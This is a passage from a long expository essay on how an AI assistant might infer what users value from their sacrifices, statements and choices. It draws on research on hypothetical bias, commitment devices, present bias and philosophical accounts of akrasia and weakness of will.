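The example assumes that cravings are equally common whatever the game is worth to the person. If cravings occurred 40% of the time when *v* was 10 and 20% of the time when it was 2, missing the interview would have a likelihood ratio of 2. With the percentages reversed, the ratio would be a half, and the sacrifice would count against the idea that he valued the game. Similarly, Gunn and colleagues note that if 80% of contaminated pots were British, a long run of positive tests would leave the probability of a British origin at 80% rather than 50%.

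The example also assumes that a craving is just as strong when he has more to lose. If no craving could make him give up more than 15, missing the interview would have to be a deliberate choice, and the ratio would return to about 2,980.

Finally, the example assumes the game is worth either 10 or 2 to the user. If it might be worth 30 to a few people, missing the interview would be some evidence that the user was one of them. How much we can conclude from an extreme sacrifice therefore depends on how common extreme values are compared with extreme lapses.

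Statisticians face the same choice when one measurement is far out of line with the rest. In *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models*, Gagnon (2025) fitted a line to 20 points, then moved the last point further and further away. The fitted line shifted towards the stray point when the model treated large errors as vanishingly rare, but not when it allowed for occasional large errors. Gagnon proves that outliers have this limited influence quite generally when the model allows for large errors and starts by treating very steep slopes as unlikely.

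The cautious model is protected against stray points, but it learns less efficiently from data that contain none. An assistant that allows for cravings has the same disadvantage. If the user never has cravings, the assistant should give missing the dinner a likelihood ratio of 55, but it will give it only 3.2.

### Measuring the cost

All these calculations assume the cost is known, and an error in it can change the result greatly. If missing the dinner cost the user 2 rather than 6, because he had been dreading it, the likelihood ratio without cravings would be 2 instead of 55. To estimate a cost, an assistant needs to know how much the person has, what they expected the cost to be, what else they could have done and who else would bear it.

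When someone gives up money, the size of the sacrifice depends mostly on their wealth. Suppose that losing half of one's savings hurts equally however large they are. A payment of $600 takes half the savings of someone with $1,200 but 1% of the savings of someone with $60,000. On this assumption, the payment hurts the poorer person about 69 times as much.

A risk or sacrifice is evidence of what someone values only to the extent that they expected it. *Dangerous Ground* (Liu, Pepe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a parent chasing a child along the edge of a cliff. Both are in danger, but only the parent knows it, so only the parent's run shows a willingness to risk a fall. In the same research, 13-month-olds watched a character jump over trenches that differed only in depth, and seemed to infer that it preferred the goal it had crossed deeper trenches to reach. Ten-month-olds did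 not do so consistently.

If the carer resigned expecting her father to recover within three months, her resignation shows that she was prepared to lose three months' pay, not two years'. Turning down the later job offer is better evidence of what she would give up for him, because by then she knew what caring for him involved.

The assistant also has to know what the alternatives were. If the carer's father could have had a place in a good nursing home, her resignation suggests that she preferred to look after him herself. If the only alternative was to leave him alone, her resignation shows only that she preferred resigning to leaving him alone. Jeon and colleagues warn that a system often has to guess which options a person was choosing between, and that a wrong guess can lead it to infer the wrong values. For example, when someone switches a robot off, the robot can infer that they preferred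 this to whatever it was about to do. If they leave it running, the robot can infer that they are content, but only if they knew there was a switch.

Sometimes other people bear part of the loss. Suppose a manager stays at the office until nine every night, and his family loses 6 units of wellbeing as a result. His wife bears 4 of those units because she has to put the children to bed alone. If he minds her loss as much as his own, he is giving up the full 6. If he gives her loss no weight, he is giving up only 2, and his late nights are much weaker evidence of devotion to his job. An assistant would therefore need some estimate of how much he minds her loss before it could infer how much he values his work.

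Some people seek out effort, so what looks like a sacrifice may not be one. Hours of hard training may be what a runner enjoys about her sport, rather than something she endures in order to race.

### When paying creates the attachment

People's values lead them to make sacrifices, but a sacrifice can also affect what they do and value afterwards. Economists call a cost that someone has already paid and can't recover a sunk cost. A consistent chooser would ignore it, but many people don't. Suppose a man has bought a theatre ticket and has to walk through heavy snow to use it. The walk is a burden of 6, the play is worth 4 to him, and not wasting the ticket is worth another 3. Together, the play and the ticket outweigh the walk, so he goes. An observer who doesn't know about the ticket concludes that the play is worth at least 6 to him.

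In *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?*, Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2007) used an experiment in Zambia to separate what a price reveals about buyers from how paying it affects them. According to a summary of the same title by the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, door-to-door sellers offered a water purifier called Clorin to about 1,260 households at a price chosen at random. Households that agreed to buy then received a random discount, so they often paid less than they had been willing to pay. The researchers later returned to ask about Clorin and test the household's water for it.

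This design separates what households were willing to give up from what they actually gave up. Some households paid the same amount after agreeing to different prices, so comparing them shows whether willingness to pay predicts use. Comparing households that agreed to the same price but received different discounts shows whether paying more itself increases use. According to the research centre J-PAL, buyers used 4% more Clorin on average when the offer price was 10% higher, so willingness to pay predicted later use. There was no sunk-cost effect, meaning that paying more did not itself make people use more.

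Clorin normally cost about 25 cents, and the researchers kept the price low so that income would not prevent people from using it. J-PAL reports no evidence that higher offer prices excluded poorer households. The trial is good evidence that small prices can reveal how much people will use something. It is weaker evidence about sacrifices such as the carer's, which may change how a person lives for years.

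Working for something may increase people's attachment to it. Psychologists call this effort justification and explain it by people's need to feel that the work was worthwhile. But effort can also make a reward less appealing. *Does effort increase or decrease reward valuation?* (2024) used a brain response to rewards to test whether the direction depends on how much control people feel they have. Rewards that took more effort produced signs of higher value when people felt in control, while rewards that took less effort did so when people felt little control. *Effort can have positive, negative, and nonmonotonic impacts on outcome value in economic choice* (Marcowski, Białaszek and Winkielman, 2025) likewise found that effort could raise or lower the value of an outcome, and that the direction could change as effort increased.

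If control matters in this way outside the laboratory, it complicates value learning. A sacrifice is better evidence of what the person already valued when they made it freely, but a free sacrifice is also more likely to have increased the attachment it seems to reveal.

An assistant therefore needs to track when each choice was made and what it could reveal then. The carer's resignation is evidence of what looking after her father meant to her before she started. Turning down the job offer is evidence of what it meant to her later, including any attachment that caring for him had created. The later choice is more useful for planning her coming year, because an attachment can be real even if effort helped to create it. But it is a poor guide to whether she would want to give up another job to look after an aunt.

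The assistant could also mistake a value it helped create for one the user already had. Suppose it persuaded a user who cared little about running to sign up for a marathon and train for six months. If the training made him care about running, he might then turn down a holiday to run the race. The assistant could correctly infer from that choice that he now valued running, but not that he had valued it all along.

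## How far statements and paid choices differ in experiments

In the online game example, how strongly the user's statement counted as evidence depended on how many people who cared little about the game would claim to care a lot. Economists have long studied a closely related question, how much more people say they would pay for something than they do pay when the money is real. They call the difference hypothetical bias.

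The question matters most for things that nobody can buy. A government that wants to know how much its citizens value the survival of a rare bird can't look up a price, so it has to ask them. Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau point out in *Truth in Consequentiality* (2012) that courts admit such answers as evidence, for example after an oil spill.

### The size of the gap

In a typical experiment, researchers ask one group of people what they would pay for an item, such as an electric juicer, and give another group the chance to buy it. They divide the average amount the first group named by the average the second group paid. A ratio of 1 means no bias, and a ratio of 2 means the average stated amount was twice the average paid.

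Several research teams have pooled these ratios. The earliest analysis, from 2001, covered 29 studies and concluded that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of about 3. Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, applied stricter rules and kept 28 of the 59 studies they found that reported both hypothetical and real amounts. Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias*, later drew on 87 studies.

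| Comparisons | Number | Mean ratio | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 83 | 2.60 | 1.35 |
| Atozou and colleagues, all | 462 | 2.11 | 1.41 |
| The same, without a correction for bias | 291 | 2.52 | 1.58 |
| The same, with a correction for bias | 171 | 1.42 | 1.08 |

The means and medians differ because a few results are extreme. Murphy and colleagues collected ratios from 0.76 to 25.08. If five experiments gave ratios of 1, 1.2, 1.35, 1.5 and 8, the mean would be 2.6, even though four of the five were 1.5 or less. So people overstated by a factor of two or three on average, but by about 40% in the typical experiment.

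The results also depend on which studies are included. Only eight comparisons in the 2001 analysis concerned how much money people would accept to give something up, rather than how much they would pay to get it. Two of the eight came from a single study, and their ratios were at least 17 times the average of the other six. That study used an auction for the real amounts and an open question for the hypothetical ones, so the change of method may explain part of the gap. Murphy and colleagues left out every study that changed methods in this way, and both they and Atozou and colleagues left out questions about giving things up. Most of the evidence is therefore about buying goods such as juicers, and has little bearing on how accurately people can say what they would accept for giving up a career.

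Many of the newer experiments also include a correction for bias. Some researchers read out a script urging people to answer as if the money were real. Others ask people afterwards how sure they are, and adjust for the doubtful answers. The estimates by Atozou and colleagues imply that the script cuts the ratio by about a quarter and the certainty question by nearly half. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, also found, from 131 studies, that both corrections help. Haghani (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, reviews other methods, including budget reminders, solemn oaths and time to think, and judges them effective overall.

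The analyses disagree about much else. Some found a smaller gap for private goods, such as food, than for public goods, such as clean rivers. Another found a larger gap for private goods, and Atozou and colleagues found no significant difference. They attribute the disagreement partly to earlier statistical models that treated several results from one study as independent. Whatever the reason, an assistant could not correct the amounts a user states by dividing them all by one standard figure.

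However, the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay seems to grow with the amount. In Murphy and colleagues' simplest model, people who say they would pay $10 pay about $10. Those who say $21.50 pay about two-thirds of that, and those who say $32.50 pay about half. If the pattern holds beyond these experiments, an assistant could take small requests roughly at face value and be more careful with large claims.

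### Answers that might change something

In most of these experiments, the first group knew their answers would have no effect. The economists Carson and Groves argued that this makes the experiments a poor guide to what economists call consequential surveys, in which people think their answers may affect a decision.

Suppose a town asks its residents to vote on whether to plant a row of trees, at a cost to each of C$25. Write *U*(trees) for a resident's utility if the town plants the trees and takes her money, and *U*(none) for her utility if it does neither. If a yes vote from her raises the probability of planting by Δ*P*, then voting yes instead of no changes her expected utility by

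Δ*P* × (*U*(trees) − *U*(none)).

This is positive only if she would rather have the trees than the money, so she can't do better than vote honestly. If Δ*P* is zero, both votes are worth the same to her, and she has no reason to think hard about the answer.

The argument holds only if she cares about the outcome, the town can make her pay, the question is a yes-or-no vote on a single project, and more yes votes make the project more likely. If the town couldn't make people pay, someone could vote for the trees and leave the bill to the neighbours.

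Vossler and colleagues asked 220 people in Quebec to vote on 12 proposals to plant trees on farmland, at prices from C$10 to C$75. In three of the four groups, the votes could lead to real payments. In one of these, a die roll picked one of the 12 proposals, and the share of yes votes became the probability that it would go ahead. If it did, everyone paid the price on their own form. The researchers had three of the projects planted. The fourth group paid nothing, but the researchers told them that a government agency would see the results.

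The average value of a roadside planting 600 metres long and three rows wide was C$45.05 in the group that used the die and C$59.63, or 32% higher, in the group that paid nothing. But the difference was no longer statistically significant when Vossler and colleagues limited the group that paid nothing to people who thought their votes had more than a weak chance of influencing policy.

This result is encouraging for stated preferences, but it has two weaknesses. The fourth group had only 55 members, and a real difference is harder to detect in a subset of so few people. The researchers also did not assign beliefs at random, so people who expected to influence policy may have differed in other ways, such as taking the exercise more seriously. Voltaire, Boto-García and Leplat found a similar pattern in a tourism survey of 927 French residents. The more strongly people believed that the survey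 mattered, the more they attended to cost and the less they said they would pay. Here too, the researchers did not assign beliefs at random.

Chopra and Vossler (2024), in *Are we doing more harm than good?*, point to evidence that most people who answer surveys about public goods already expect their answers to have some economic consequence. If so, ordinary surveys may be more accurate than the laboratory comparisons suggest, and corrections designed for purely hypothetical questions may not suit these surveys.

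Even an honest vote gives only an upper or a lower limit on what the project is worth to the voter. Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, examined 120 sets of such votes. In 22% of the comparisons between two prices, more people accepted the higher price than the lower one. Small samples may explain much of these reversals, but an assistant that learns from one person has a sample of only one.

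An instruction to an assistant is usually consequential in the sense that the assistant will act on it. When the novelist asks for two free hours every evening, he gets them, but he doesn't have to give anything up, because he can dismiss the reminder when the evening comes. His request is like a vote for trees that the neighbours will fund. The assistant could get a more informative answer by tying the question to what he would give up. For example, it might tell him that keeping Tuesdays free means declining his friend's weekly quiz, and ask whether to send the message now.

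An assistant often needs to know the order of someone's priorities more than how much they would pay for each. If the carer exaggerated the importance of her career and her father by the same factor, their order wouldn't change. According to Vossler and colleagues, earlier experiments found that people overstate the total they would pay but are fairly accurate about how much one feature is worth compared with another. In the Quebec experiment, though, the group that paid nothing also put a higher value on each extra metre and each extra row of trees. Relative statements may be more accurate than absolute ones, but they can still be biased.

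### Written instructions and past choices

Ellis and Huang compared written instructions with choices in a setting much closer to an AI assistant's. In their lottery experiment, an AI agent predicted people's later choices slightly better from their earlier choices (74%) than from their instructions (71%). A standard economic model of risk attitudes, fitted to the same earlier choices, did about as well (75%).

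Which choices the agent saw mattered more than how many. Seeing two choices between closely matched lotteries could help the agent as much as the instructions did. With no information about the person, the agent was 65% accurate. Seeing two easy choices, where one lottery was obviously better, raised its accuracy only to 68%, because nearly everyone answers them the same way. For the same reason, in the earlier example, playing the game on a free evening revealed almost nothing about the user.

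The instructions did worse mainly because people found them hard to write. People's instructions averaged 239 characters and used the words "highest" and "chance" five times as often as the instructions Claude wrote from the same people's choices. Claude's versions averaged 1,546 characters and worked about as well as the choices themselves, so the information can be put into words. GPT-5.4 wrote instructions no better than people did, and its versions reached only 71%.

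Results also varied widely between people. Choices worked better for 46%, instructions worked better for 28%, and there was no difference for the rest. The results depended a lot on how far someone's choices departed from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Suppose you prefer $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $40. The theory implies that you should also prefer a 25% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $40, because both chances are a quarter of what they were. Many people switch to the $40 option. Among those who never made such a switch, choices and instructions worked about equally well. Each switch, out of a possible four, lowered the accuracy of instructions by about 4 points and the accuracy of choices by less than 3.

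Most people (82%) picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. Those who preferred to rely on their instructions believed, on average, that the instructions would do better, when they did worse. A settings page that let users choose between "follow what I say" and "follow what I do" would therefore not solve the problem of people picking the worse source.

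How specific a stated preference is may matter as much as whether people state it or show it through behaviour. Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used data on 1,396 people who had said how much they cared about seven qualities in an AI system's answers and had then rated 29,347 answers. People who put a quality first favoured models that others saw as strong on it, but their stated priorities did not predict which measurable features of a text they would reward. Specific requests were a better guide. People who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had asked in an earlier conversation.

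Neither experiment required people to give up much. Rating something required no sacrifice, and although choosing one lottery meant giving up another, the two were worth nearly the same in the hard questions. Ellis and Huang's participants earned $12 on average, including $5 for taking part, and each of their own later choices had a 1 in 52 chance of being the one that counted. The experiment shows that choices can be slightly better evidence than hastily written instructions, but it doesn't show whether resigning from a job is better evidence than a statement.

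### Scoring behaviour against behaviour

Both lines of research treat later behaviour as the right answer. Murphy and colleagues explicitly assume that real payments are unbiased measures of what people would truly pay. By their standard and Ellis and Huang's, a statement that disagrees with behaviour is wrong by definition.

Suppose a cyclist says in a survey that he would pay $60 for a good helmet, then buys one for $30 when he is in a hurry at the shop. An economist would record a ratio of 2 between the stated and paid amounts and conclude that he had overstated the helmet's value. He may have, but he may equally have been right in the survey and careless in the shop, which would give the same ratio.

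A similar doubt affects Ellis and Huang's finding that choices have the biggest advantage over instructions for people who depart from expected utility theory. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which they can act on but struggle to describe. If so, their choices give the agent accurate information that their instructions leave out. But if the departures are mistakes, the agent with access to past choices does better partly because it has learned to repeat them. Philosophers and economists have argued for decades about which reading is right, and measuring how well an agent predicts more of the same behaviour can't settle the question.

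Some evidence suggests that part of the gap is an error in what people say. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options than when they named a sum. They suggest that choosing reminds people of alternatives, and that people who consider few alternatives offer to pay more. Someone who forgot about the rent when answering a survey would probably agree, once reminded, that their answer was too high. Payment is a better guide in that case because it forces a comparison the person would want to make anyway, but it has no such advantage when the person already had the alternatives in mind. To find out how common each case is, researchers would need a measure of people's interests that does not depend on their later choices.

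### Where choices are a poor guide to interests

A few choices leave people worse off whatever they value. Many American employers add money to a worker's pension savings in proportion to what the worker puts in. Workers older than 59½ can withdraw the money without a penalty, so those who don't contribute enough to get the full addition are turning down money. Beshears and colleagues report that when researchers explained this to some of them in a two-page survey, those outside the plan still didn't join, but this doesn't show that they preferred to have less money.

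Retirement saving meets all five conditions under which Beshears and colleagues expect choices to depart from people's interests. The first is passive choice, which explains why enrolment at four companies depended so heavily on what happened to staff who did nothing. Some people put off changing a default they know is wrong for them because one more day's delay does so little harm, and others treat the default as advice.

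The second is complexity. The share of workers who join a pension plan is 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten extra funds on its menu. Two firms offered one ready-made combination of savings rate and investments to workers who had not joined, and kept all the other options. Enrolment rose by 10 to 22 percentage points. The workers' interests had not changed, so at least one set of choices, before or after the offer, must have been a poor guide to those interests.

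People also choose badly when they have little experience, and they save for retirement only once. They seem to learn little from other people's losses. When Enron, WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt, many of their employees lost retirement savings they had invested in company shares. Workers at other American firms did little to reduce their holdings of their own employers' shares. In surveys, workers on average rated their employer's shares as safer than a diversified fund.

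The fourth condition is marketing. Funds that track the same index of 500 American companies are nearly identical investments, but some charge about ten times as much as others, and differences in customer service don't explain the gap. People who picked cheap funds reported more confidence in their decision than people who picked expensive ones, so Beshears and colleagues suggest trusting a choice more when the person who made it says they are confident it was right.

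The last condition is a delay between costs and benefits, which can lead people to plan one thing and then do another, a pattern known as present bias.

These conditions apply to sacrifices as well as to pension forms. A sacrifice is rarely passive, but someone can knowingly give up a lot while misjudging a complicated situation or responding to an advertisement. Large sacrifices also tend to be rare, so people get little practice at them. The carer had never looked after an invalid before she resigned, and she could not use what she learned to make that decision again. Turning down the later offer is better evidence for this reason too.

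Beshears and colleagues recommend giving more weight to the choices of experienced people. The gambler has been betting for eighteen months and knows how it usually ends, so if only experience mattered, an assistant should treat his latest bet as a better guide to his interests than his first. But two of the other conditions still give the assistant reason to doubt that the latest bet reflects his interests, because bookmakers advertise heavily and each bet offers excitement now in exchange for a loss later.

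## Acting against one's own judgement

When someone calls one option the best and then picks another, they may have been insincere or changed their mind. Philosophers have long argued about a third possibility, called akrasia, in which the person still thinks the first option is better but freely acts against that belief. If akrasia happens, even a deliberate, fully informed choice that requires a large sacrifice may not show what the person thinks best.

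### Whether anyone knowingly chooses the worse option

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) gives the philosopher Donald Davidson's 1970 definition of akrasia. A person acts akratically if they do something intentionally, believe that an alternative is open to them, and judge that the alternative would be better, all things considered. Suppose the would-be novelist gets his reminder at seven o'clock. He thinks it would be better to write and nothing prevents him, but he turns on the television. This is akrasia by Davidson's definition, as long as he really holds that judgement at seven.

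In Plato's *Protagoras* (translated by Lamb, 1924), Socrates denies that anyone knowingly acts against their own judgement. Most people would say that pleasure had overcome the novelist's better knowledge. Socrates gets his companions to agree that pleasures are bad only when they lead to greater pain or deprive us of greater pleasures. "Good" and "pleasant" are then two names for the same thing, so the popular explanation becomes that a man knowingly chose what was worse because something good overcame him, which Socrates finds ridiculous. In his view, the man misjudged the size of the pleasures, which look larger when they are near, as objects do, because he lacks the "art of measurement" that would correct for distance. If Socrates is right, the novelist's choice shows what he believed was good for him at seven o'clock, but he may have been badly wrong.

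The twentieth-century philosopher R. M. Hare went further, holding that anyone who sincerely thinks he ought to do something, and is able to, does it. People who seem to be exceptions either can't do otherwise or don't mean what they say. For Hare, the novelist either could not turn the television off, or means by "I ought to write" only that other people would say so. An observer who accepted this could ignore what the novelist says and check only whether he was able to write.

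The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that many ordinary lapses fit neither description. It cites J. L. Austin's story of taking two portions of ice cream at a college dinner when there was only one for each guest. Austin didn't snatch the ice cream or gobble it, and he points out that people often give in to temptation calmly.

Davidson was certain that akrasia exists, but he also accepted two principles that seem to rule it out. The first is that if people judge one action better than another, they want to do it more. The second is that when they act intentionally, they do what they want more. He resolved the conflict by distinguishing the judgement that all one's reasons, taken together, favour an action from the conclusion that the action is better. A detective can see that all the evidence he has points to Colonel Mustard without yet concluding that Mustard is guilty. Similarly,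 the novelist can see that all his reasons, taken together, favour writing, yet conclude that television is better and act on that. He doesn't contradict himself, but he is irrational because he breaks the principle that people should do what all their available reasons support.

On Davidson's account, the act does express a judgement, but an observer can't tell without asking whether the person's reasons as a whole support it. Many later philosophers think people can go further against their own judgement than Davidson allowed. Michael Bratman describes a man, Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine and needs a clear head the next morning. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam replies that he thinks it best to stop but is drinking anyway.

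Tenenbaum, in *Akrasia and Irrationality*, asks why a person's assent to a judgement should be better evidence of what they think they have most reason to do than their behaviour is. Sam may change his mind when he picks up the glass and change it back when he puts it down, in which case he never acts against the judgement he holds at the time.

Tenenbaum answers with the case of a divorce lawyer whose famous client has told her scandalous stories. The lawyer knows why repeating them would be wrong and could end her career, and she has resisted the temptation many times. At a party she finally tells one, and regrets it immediately. If she had changed her mind, she would have dropped a stable and well-founded judgement for reasons she knew to be bad, with no new information, and then returned to it within minutes. The simpler explanation is that she acted against her judgement.

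An assistant could look for the same pattern in a user's history by checking how long they had held the judgement, whether they had learned anything new before the lapse, and how soon afterwards they returned to their earlier view. Most Sundays the gambler says he wants to stop, which suggests a stable judgement, but many of those Sundays follow a loss. It would help to know whether he also says it after a win.

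### Broken resolutions

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton (2003) argues that weakness of will differs from akrasia. He imagines a man who accepts every argument for giving up meat but keeps eating it. The man is weak-willed if he has repeatedly vowed to stop and gives in whenever he sees a steak. If he cheerfully admits that he has never intended to stop, he is akratic but not weak-willed.

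Holton's account of weakness of will centres on resolutions, which are intentions that people form partly to resist desires they expect to have later. Someone shows weakness of will when they unreasonably revise a resolution because of those desires. Revising a resolution can be reasonable. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, is merely stubborn if they keep to it once they are desperately thirsty.

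An observer who sees only the act can't detect weakness of will in this sense. A man eating a steak looks the same whether or not he swore off meat that morning. The observer needs to know what the man resolved, why he resolved it, and whether he had a good reason to reconsider. Tenenbaum gives the example of a man with anorexic tendencies who resolves to eat no more desserts, then decides that he should enjoy himself more and accepts one. An assistant that simply defended his earlier resolution would be supporting his anorexic tendencies.

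Holton first claimed that his account matched what ordinary people mean by weakness of will. Holton and May (2012) then ran experiments on how people use the phrase. Their paper, *What in the world is weakness of will?*, concluded that the ordinary idea has no single definition and that several factors affect whether people apply it. Whatever we call them, akrasia and broken resolutions leave different evidence. Akrasia conflicts with what the person thinks at the time, so an assistant would have to ask them then, whereas it may already have on file the earlier plan that a broken resolution goes against.

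People can also keep a resolution for too long. Yao (2017), in *Strong-willed Akrasia*, argues that strength of will and akrasia can go together, so strength of will is not simply a virtue. The carer might be an example. Suppose she resolved to look after her father to the end, but now thinks he would do just as well in a nursing home and that she should go back to work. If she stays out of sheer determination, her sacrifice is large and deliberate, but it goes against her own judgement.

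Lapses are also easier to see than successful resistance. Holton notes that people who hold out against a strong inclination show physical signs of effort, such as a faster pulse and higher blood pressure. A system that learns from a smoker's purchases will record the cigarettes he bought but not his effort to resist others.

A system that rewarded agreement between words and deeds would also wrongly favour people who rationalise their lapses over people who admit them. The philosopher Alison McIntyre compares two people who break the same resolution. One admits that she is doing the wrong thing, and the other persuades himself that it was the right thing after all. His words match his behaviour, but McIntyre thinks the first person has usually done better, because she has at least stayed clear about her reasons.

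### Present bias

Economists model one common cause of broken plans by assuming that a person gives full weight to whatever happens today and multiplies the value of everything later by the same factor, such as 0.6. Suppose he can have a reward worth 6 on one day or one worth 9 the day after.

| When he chooses | Value of the 6 | Value of the 9 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week ahead | 3.6 | 5.4 | 9 |
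| On the day of the smaller reward | 6 | 5.4 | 6 |

A week ahead, both rewards are in the future, so the factor shrinks them by the same proportion and he prefers the 9. On the day the 6 becomes available, the factor shrinks only the 9, and he takes the 6. With these rewards, any factor below two-thirds would make him switch.

A smoker may switch in this way before every cigarette. Holton describes someone who wants to quit soon but each time prefers to smoke one more. He never quits, because a single cigarette does little harm and he can always stop after it.

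Present bias also changes what an observer can infer from a sacrifice. For someone with a factor of 0.6, the timing matters:

- If he pays 6 today for a benefit that comes later, the benefit must be worth at least 10 to him, because 0.6 × 10 = 6. A sacrifice of this kind is stronger evidence than it looks.
- If he enjoys something today that will cost him 10 later, it need be worth only 6 to him. The gambler's excitement comes before he has to live without the money, so his losses exaggerate how much betting is worth to him.
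- If he refuses to pay 6 today for a later benefit, the benefit could still be worth almost 10. The novelist's evenings of television therefore don't prove that he values the television more than the book.

The choice of the 9 arguably reveals the person's interests better than the choice of the 6, because nothing about the rewards changes between the two choices in the table except how close they are. He prefers the 9 on every day but one, and if he regrets the next morning that he took the 6, his judgements before and after agree, as the lawyer's did. Many economists use the earlier choice as their standard for this reason.

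The choices can't establish that standard, because they contradict each other. The person choosing on the day may also know more than he did when he made the plan. He may have discovered that he is ill or exhausted, or a friend may have turned up. The plan can also be flawed. Someone who agrees in January to give a speech in June, for example, may give too little thought to the work involved.

Even the switch doesn't prove he is present-biased. Suppose he weights every day equally but believes that any reward promised for later has only a 60% chance of arriving. His expected values then match the table, and he makes the same two choices because he sensibly distrusts promises. The earlier choice is the better guide to his interests when he trusts that the reward will come, learns nothing new in between, and wishes afterwards that he had waited.

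### Paying to keep a promise to oneself

People who expect to change their minds can restrict or penalise their own later choices, an arrangement that economists call a commitment device. Costly behaviour then supports the stated goal. The gambler risks nothing by saying on a Sunday that he wants to stop, but he would risk $500 if he gave it to his sister and agreed that she could keep it if he bet again.

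*A triple test for behavioral economics models and public health policy* describes the CARES experiment, in which the economists Giné, Karlan and Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account. Those who opened one would get their money back after six months only if they passed a nicotine test. About 11% of the smokers offered an account opened one. Smokers who were offered an account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test at six months than those who weren't, and the difference persisted in surprise tests at a year.

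The offer was made at random, so the higher pass rate is good evidence that it helped some people quit. The deposit is less clear evidence about a particular smoker, because its expected cost depends on how likely he thinks he is to fail. With a $50 deposit, a smoker who is sure he will quit expects to lose only the use of his money for six months, while one who thinks he has a 60% chance of failing expects to lose $30. The second smoker makes the bigger sacrifice for the same goal, though he is less likely to reach it.

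The other 89% may also have wanted to quit. Some may have had no money to spare or not trusted the bank, and others may have been too confident to think they needed help. In the example with rewards of 6 and 9, suppose the person wrongly believes that his factor will be 0.84 on the day. He expects to value the 9 at 7.56 and wait for it, so he won't pay anything to remove the temptation. But his factor on the day is 0.6, so he values the 9 at 5.4 and takes the 6.

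Even people who commit to a plan often misjudge themselves. *When Commitment Fails* reports an experiment in which people on low incomes could open an account that required regular payments, and chose their own savings plan and the penalty for breaking it. The offer greatly increased average bank savings, but 55% of those who opened an account defaulted and lost money. They may have defaulted because the penalties they chose were too small to hold them to the plan.

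Some people never really choose their commitments. According to *Some Middle School Students Want Behavior Commitment Devices*, 36.2% of pupils joined a commitment scheme when they had to sign up, and 52.9% were in it when the school enrolled them unless they objected. Joining did not affect their behaviour. Like the nurse's 3% pension contribution, membership by default is not a knowing sacrifice.

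### What demand for commitment reveals

The best evidence on who signs up, and why, comes from a gym in the American Midwest. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) offered 1,248 members a choice between a guaranteed $80 and $80 only if they visited a minimum number of times in four weeks. The second option can never pay more than the first, so on the usual interpretation anyone who picks it wants help with self-control. When the target was 8 visits, 64% picked it, compared with 49% for 12 visits and 32% for 16.

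The 12-visit contract increased visits by 3.51 among members who had wanted it and by 4.04 among those who had not wanted it but got it anyway. The effect of a contract on someone's behaviour is therefore poor evidence that they wanted to change.

Carrera and colleagues also offered members $80 on condition that they went to the gym *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted, depending on the threshold. Of those who had chosen a contract for more visits, nearly half also chose the contract for fewer visits at the same threshold. Someone who wants to go at least 12 times can't also want to hold herself to 11 or fewer, so many members must have chosen for some other reason. Carrera and colleagues suggest that some misjudged what the contracts were worth and others liked to say yes. Few seem to have confused the two offers, since members who expected to go more often also thought,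 correctly, that they were less likely to stay under the limit.

Even a few mistakes can make a commitment hard to interpret. In one illustration by Carrera and colleagues, 5% of people want a contract and everyone has a 10% chance of picking the wrong option. Then 14% of people will choose the contract, but only about a third of them want it, even though a person who wants it is nine times as likely to choose it as one who doesn't.

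Carrera and colleagues measured the wish for self-control in another way, by asking members how often they expected to go and how much they would pay for a reward on each visit. A member who expects to go 8 times should value an extra $1 a visit at about $8. If she would pay $10, the other $2 suggests that she wants the reward partly because it will get her to the gym. By a cautious estimate, members would pay on average $1.20 more than they expected to earn from each extra dollar per visit, so they seemed to want to go more often than they expected to.

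This measure hardly predicted who chose the contracts. The researchers told some members how often they had been in the past and that people at the gym tend to overestimate their visits. These members would pay more for rewards that changed their behaviour, but 8 percentage points fewer of them chose contracts for more visits. A person who knows her weakness has good reason to avoid a contract that will cost her $80 if she fails.

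Carrera and colleagues estimate that the members' true factor was 0.55, though members believed it was 0.84 on average. The same model implies that members who took the contracts lost an average of $8 to $19, depending on the target. Many missed the target, and others put off going and then crammed in too many visits at the end.

The result may not apply to smokers or savers, and the members were deciding about $80 of the researchers' money, not their own. Still, an assistant should not treat a commitment as proof of what someone wants, or a refusal to commit as proof that they didn't mean what they said. A user who repeatedly commits himself to the same goal, at his own expense and after failing before, gives much better evidence of what he wants than one who accepts a single offer.

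### When the action is wiser than the judgement

In the examples so far, the person would usually have done better to follow their judgement. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that people sometimes do better by acting against it. Her example is Emily, a student who has always believed she should finish her doctorate in chemistry. Emily grows restless and sad and loses her motivation, but whenever she reconsiders, she discounts these feelings and decides to carry on. In fact her talents don't suit chemistry, and the students who thrive on the course are very different from her. One day she leaves on impulse, still believing she should stay.

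Arpaly thinks Emily acts rationally without knowing it. To her, Emily's judgement that she should stay is "just another belief", and leaving fits better with most of Emily's other beliefs and desires. *Rational Akrasia* (2009) quotes Arpaly as saying that acting against one's judgement may be a little irrational, but following a very bad judgement can be much worse.

The most famous case is Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who travels with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. Huck believes he ought to hand Jim over, because he thinks of him as Miss Watson's property, but he can't bring himself to do it. He expects to go to hell for this, so by his own reckoning he is making an enormous sacrifice. An assistant that relied on Huck's stated principles would help him write to Miss Watson, whereas one that gave more weight to what he was willing to suffer would learn that he cares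 about Jim.

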